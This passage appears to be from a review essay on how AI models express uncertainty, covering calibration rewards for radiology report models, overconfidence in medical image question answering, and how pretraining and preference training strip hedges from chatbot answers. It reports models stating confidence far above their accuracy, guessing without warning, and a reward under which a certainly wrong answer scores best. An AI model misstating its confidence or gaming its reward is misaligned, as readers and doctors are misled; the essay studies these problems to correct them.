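| 0.90 | −0.76 | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | −1.39 | −0.29 | **0.70** |

The Brier reward is the negative of the squared error, and it is also proper. The linear reward gives $\hat p$ for a right sentence and $1 - \hat p$ for a wrong one. It isn't proper, and a model trained on it would learn to assign near-certainty to any sentence more likely right than wrong.

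The choice between the two proper rules matters if training also changes the answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds one point for a correct answer to the Brier reward. If a model accurately states its probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is then *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If the logarithmic reward replaces the Brier reward, a model that accurately states 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

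A language model trained with the Brier version had an ECE of 0.03 on questions that require combining several facts, compared with 0.37 when trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62% and 63%. On other kinds of questions, the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

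ConRad can use the logarithmic rule safely because it trains only the confidence numbers, not the report. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, had already introduced this separation for factual questions. It describes the reward as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet.

### ConRad's numbers and three readers

Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied ConRad to MedGemma, using 3,000 MIMIC-CXR studies for whole reports and 1,500 for sentences. They scored correctness with GREEN, in which a language model compares the generated report with the radiologist's and weighs matching findings against significant errors.

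For whole reports, ConRad's training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.64 to 0.11. That drop alone isn't impressive, because the average report scored only 0.25 for correctness, and a model that always stated 25% confidence would have an ECE near zero. The correlation between confidence and correctness, which is more informative, rose from 0.14 to 0.43. On IU-Xray, a collection ConRad had not trained on, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.03. A separate network that uses MedGemma's internal state did almost as well on MIMIC-CXR, with an ECE of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.37.

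Single sentences were harder. The ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.24, and the AUC for telling supported sentences from unsupported ones rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The paper gives the share of supported sentences above several cutoffs, from which we can work out the share in each band:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,683 | 28% |
| 6 or 7 | 2,528 | 40% |
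| 8 or 9 | 2,053 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

Sentences with higher confidence scores are more often correct, but the scores are still much too high. A proper scoring rule guarantees calibrated probabilities only for a model that earns the highest possible reward, and this one did not. A radiologist could still use the scores to find the sentences most likely to be wrong. Deleting those sentences would be a mistake, since many are correct. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept only the sentences with a confidence of 10, the GREEN score fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

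Three raters also scored every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The model's confidence had a correlation of 0.27 with a report's average rating, compared with 0.07 before training. Under a stricter standard, which required a majority of raters to accept every sentence, the correlation was 0.10, compared with −0.04 before training. The paper describes ConRad's scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgment, but with 50 reports, a correlation of 0.10 can't be distinguished from zero, and even 0.27 is borderline.

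### Overconfidence in answers about medical images

Without such training, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight general-purpose open models on medical visual question answering (questions about scans and other medical images). Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed in meaning.

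All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models weren't less overconfident. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right 56% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, and the 32-billion-parameter version was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Asking the models to state their confidence, reason step by step or consider penalties for mistakes didn't reliably reduce overconfidence either.

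Byun and colleagues corrected models' stated confidence with Platt scaling, the same two-number fit to labeled cases that can correct a contrastive model's probabilities. It cut the average ECE of the medium-sized models from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones. Platt scaling can't change how answers rank by confidence, so a confident mistake still ranks above a hesitant correct answer. To change the ranking, they added a second measurement, which compares responses to the original image and a slightly altered version to detect answers that don't depend properly on the image. This raised the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by 5.3 points on average, and 100 to 200 labeled examples were enough to fit the combined formula.

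ConRad's sentence scores are a good candidate for Platt scaling because they are in the right order but too high. UR2-MLLM's hedges would be harder to correct because a word like "appears" has no number to adjust.

### What counts as being right

Of the two approaches, only ConRad avoids the imprecision of hedging phrases. Its reward defines what an "8" means, so it doesn't matter whether two radiologists use "likely" differently. UR2-MLLM learns from reports both which hedging words to use and where to express doubt, and the rewriting adds further distortions.

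But ConRad still relies on reports to define a correct statement. Suppose 100 X-rays show similar hazy patches, and 40 of the patients have pneumonia. The radiologists wrote "pneumonia" in 10 reports, "possible pneumonia" in 60 and "no pneumonia" in 30. If the model writes "pneumonia" for all 100, the confidence that maximizes its reward depends on how GREEN's language model treats the 60 hedged reports. That confidence is 70% if they count as support and 10% if they don't, while the true rate is 40%. This is the same choice as between U-Ones and U-Zeros, but a language model now makes it case by case. A true statement also counts as an error if the radiologist didn't mention the finding.

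The generated report can also contain hedges, because ConRad doesn't change MedGemma's wording. "Possible pneumonia, confidence 8" then means the radiologist's report probably supports the statement that pneumonia is possible, but a doctor could easily read it as an 80% chance of pneumonia.

Improving the reference would fix more of this than improving the reward. ConRad needed only 3,000 studies, not many more than Wang and colleagues paired with CT reports. A model could therefore learn how confident to be from CT findings, though the bias in who gets a CT scan would remain.

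## Language models trained on human hedging and human preferences

General language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn hedging phrases from a far wider range of writers than radiology models do. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Hedging in this text is inconsistent, much as it is in radiology reports. Developers then usually train the models to produce answers that people prefer. If people's ratings favor confident wording, this second stage can lead chatbots to hedge too little, whereas some radiologists hedge too much because they fear lawsuits.

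### "I'm sure" in questions and answers

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) describes an early test in which models completed answers to trivia questions after one of 50 phrases was added. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's". Over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedging phrases and 40% after confident ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it had learned that confident people are more often right. Much of the difference came from phrases such as "We realize it's", which take the truth of the answer for granted and are an odd way to begin one. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which was right 82% of the time after hedging phrases and 79% after confident ones.

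To find an explanation, the researchers examined posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites included in a popular pretraining collection. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people answering wrote "I think" to be polite. Of 100 sampled uses of "100%", 44 were negated and only three expressed complete certainty.

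Nobody retrained a model without those posts, so their role is inferred, but the pattern resembles defensive hedging in radiology. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes other reasons people hedge more, such as talking to someone of higher rank. It also cites a finding that people take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two are equally common.

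Hedging habits also differ between languages, and models reproduce the differences. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59% of the confidence markers GPT-4o used in Japanese were hedges, while 80% of those it used in Mandarin expressed certainty. A model could therefore sound much more confident in one language than in another while being equally unsure in both.

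### Average readings of "possible"

Most models come close to the average human reading of an uncertainty phrase when asked directly what it means. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. They asked ten models the same kind of question, using 14 phrases. GPT-4's average answer for a phrase was 4.6 points from the human average, compared with 8.9 points for a typical individual. The models' answers also varied much less than people's.

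The models estimated a speaker's confidence less accurately when they had prior information about whether the statement was true. For trivia statements, six of the better models gave estimates that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For the word "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed much less of this bias. A language model that summarizes a report of "possible pneumonia" might therefore strengthen or weaken the hedge depending on the information it already has about the patient.

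Newer models still track human averages. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases and compared the results with a synthesis of 20 human studies. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models placed at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human figure is a poor summary because people split between readings near zero and near 50%.

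Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a probability, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what probability that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points from the original probability. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than the 25-point average error it would have had by always answering 50%.

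Language models can interpret hedges more easily than they can use them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined the hedges that 13 models used when answering questions from 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it. A hedge's value was the average confidence of the sentences that contained it. For example, if "probably" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its value would be 0.7.

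For GPT-5, these values differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on average within a dataset, and by 0.26 when the sentences came from a different one. The order of the phrases looked more stable only because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the average correlation between two datasets' rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for one of the smaller models. So a model's confidence when it writes "probably" depends on the subject, much as a radiologist's "likely" was right at different rates for edema and atelectasis. These models had also been through later training, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

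### Raters, reward models and model judges

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public collections of preference comparisons and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. They concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty. These rates alone can't establish that, because the hedged answers may also have been wrong more often, and a careful rater would then reject more of them. As further evidence, they report that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before preference training, and fewer afterward.

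In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers that were otherwise unchanged. On average, a correct answer beat a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct one included the hedge.

Hedging a wrong answer rarely improved its score, although it should, because the hedge warns the reader. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the reward model at the top of a public leaderboard scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 2.4% of the time. On the same questions, it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time. The bias isn't inevitable, because one of the other reward models scored hedged wrong answers higher on one of the four datasets.

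Language models also serve as judges that score other models' answers. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's correct answers when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when hedges were added. A smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, went from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo showed no such drop. A benchmark scored by GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B would therefore give a model lower scores for hedging its correct answers.

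Nine human judges with the same reference answers were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people don't mark down hedged answers when they can check the facts. Raters without reference answers may instead treat confidence as a sign of quality.

An answer can also get a lower rating and still be more useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which 210 people judged a model's moves in a puzzle from the messages it sent:

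| Message | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 78% |
| Description of the move | 67.3 | 57% |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 36% |
| Hedged according to the model's own uncertainty | 61.5 | 50% |

If a developer used perceived correctness as the reward, training would favor the generic messages, which led people to accept the most wrong moves.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

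A preference for confident wording rewards overconfidence even when accuracy is equal. Suppose two models each answer 50 easy questions, getting 45 right, and 50 hard ones, getting 15 right. One never hedges, and the other hedges on all the hard questions. A rater gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.2 for a hedge:

| | Never hedges | Hedges on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
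| Average rating | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 40 | 5 |

The rater prefers the first model, although its readers get 40 wrong answers without a warning.

The bias doesn't have to be that large. Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 55% of the time. A standard reward model represents this as a difference in reward, Δr, equal to log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Preference training often maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, where a number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the odds of a plain answer are:

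$$\frac{\pi(\text{plain})}{\pi(\text{hedged})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{plain})}{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. If the original model hedged half of its answers, the odds of an unhedged answer start at 1. With β = 0.1 they rise to 7.4, so the trained model hedges 12% of the time. With β = 0.05 it hedges 2%. Real training stops short of the optimum, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preference training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the same way.

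Losing hedges matters because readers treat plain statements as confident ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of a model's answers to difficult questions about capital cities. Participants chose to rely on the model nearly 90% of the time when the answer began with a plain "The answer is", about as often as when it began with an expression of certainty. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

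### Guessing in current models

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions and recorded the hedges they used unprompted. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the models hedged so rarely that the wording separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of only 0.56.

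Each question also had a version with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% of answers to the complete questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of those to the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

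Another way to judge a model's wording is to compare how decisive a statement sounds with the model's internal confidence in it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounded completely certain would score about 0.5.

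### Rewarding better hedges

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame much of the guessing on tests that award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess can only raise the score. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

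$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to compare models' decisions with their stated confidence.

Penalizing wrong answers teaches a model when to abstain, but not what "probably" should mean. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues train a model's wording through its effect on a reader. The model writes a passage, the reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and a proper scoring rule turns that forecast into the model's reward. Suppose a claim is true 40% of the time, and the reader takes "probably" to mean 70% and "perhaps" to mean 40%. With a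 logarithmic score, "probably" scores −0.87 on average and "perhaps" scores −0.67, so training favors "perhaps". What other writers meant by the two words matters only if it affects how the reader interprets them.

During training, however, the reader is another language model. If it interprets "possible" as 51% and people interpret it differently, the writer learns to use the word as the model interprets it rather than as people do. The bias that Belem and colleagues found would also interfere, because a model's prior beliefs about a claim may lead it to give the hedge too little weight. Training with human readers would avoid this but cost much more.

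Other methods match a model's hedges to its internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to add the hedge that people interpret, on average, as the probability closest to the model's confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) lists this training among methods that improved the calibration of hedges. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt that assigns a fixed number to each phrase, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.71 for "likely". The prompt closely resembles Panicek and Hricak's lexicon for radiologists, but they print the lexicon in the report, while a chatbot's user would not normally see the prompt.

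A hedge that matches a model's internal confidence can still mislead if that confidence is wrong, as it often was for the models that Byun and colleagues tested on medical images. If a model made the same mistake every time, its answers would be worded with certainty.

Fein and colleagues instead repaired the reward models. They averaged a reward model's internal state over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each state *h* that lies along that direction:

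$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

This cut the average penalty for a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also became more selective about when they preferred plain answers. On MMLU, the leaderboard model preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged one 65% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly, and 34% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%.

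Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the repaired rewards, so we don't know whether doing so would improve the model's hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can shift the pressure to another. A model no longer rewarded for sounding sure might instead be rewarded for longer or more flattering answers.

### How far the analogy with radiology holds

Contrastive image–text models and language models both learn what a hedging phrase means from how people use it. The contrastive loss leaves out the base rate, but a language model captures it by learning how often a phrase follows a particular context.

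A language model can also use more context to distinguish different usages. In the worked example, writers A and B used "cannot exclude pneumonia" differently, and a contrastive model that couldn't tell the writers apart learned a compromise between the two usages. A language model that has just read a page of A's reports may recognize the style and predict A's usage. Problems arise when a chatbot has to answer in a single voice and nothing in the question indicates which writer's usage of "possible" the reader expects.

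In practice, the most important difference is how easily developers can check the result. They can ask a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers, count how often it is right when it says "probably", and train it again. For a chest X-ray, each reliable answer may require a CT scan, a biopsy or a panel of radiologists. The ease of checking depends more on the subject than on the type of model. ConRad also trained a generative model, but its reference answers still came from radiologists' reports.

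The research on language models has the same gap as the research on image–text models. None of these studies trained language models on versions of the same text with different hedging, so they can't separate the effect of inconsistent phrases from the effects of everything else in pretraining. The evidence that reward models are biased is stronger, because Fein and colleagues changed only the wording.

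### When human usage is the specification

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers can rarely write that intention down in full, so they use human text and ratings to specify it. If people use a word inconsistently, the model learns some average of their usage, which may not be what anyone meant.

Suppose, for example, that 29% of readers take "possible" to mean a 5% chance and the other 71% take it to mean 50%. The average is 37%, so a model might learn to write "possible" for claims that are true 37% of the time. The model would be perfectly calibrated to the average reading, but the first group's estimates would be 32 points too low and the second group's 13 points too high.

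Pooled ratings can also hide disagreement between raters. If a reward model trained on them gives two answers the same reward, every rater may have been indifferent, or half may have strongly preferred one answer and half the other. A developer might want to handle these cases very differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that such a model can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That is too strong, since a unanimous preference should produce a larger difference in reward.

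The best reply is that human usage only has to be the starting point. A developer can teach a model the ordinary meaning of "likely" from text and then correct the model's usage against outcomes, as Band and colleagues do. If claims marked "likely" turn out to be true half the time, the model can learn to use a weaker word, even if people would still say "likely". This reply is convincing for factual questions, and a model that states a number doesn't need to rely on how readers interpret a word on average.

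It works less well when outcomes are late or incomplete. A doctor may never learn whether a patient with "possible pneumonia" had it, and the patients who get a CT scan are not typical of those who don't. The problem is worse for advice about a career or a lawsuit, because nobody observes what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

Raters may disagree about whether an answer is fair, too blunt or too risky to give, and no later event will prove one of them right. The "arguably" in "This is arguably unfair" therefore can't be calibrated against how often such claims turn out to be true. More ratings would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't settle whether the average is the right target.

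Learning from individuals could help with some of this. A model could learn that one doctor reads "possible" as 20% and another as 50%, and choose its words for each. But using the same approach for questions such as which requests to refuse would give every user a separate standard. The developer has to decide whose judgment counts, and can't find that decision in the text or the ratings.
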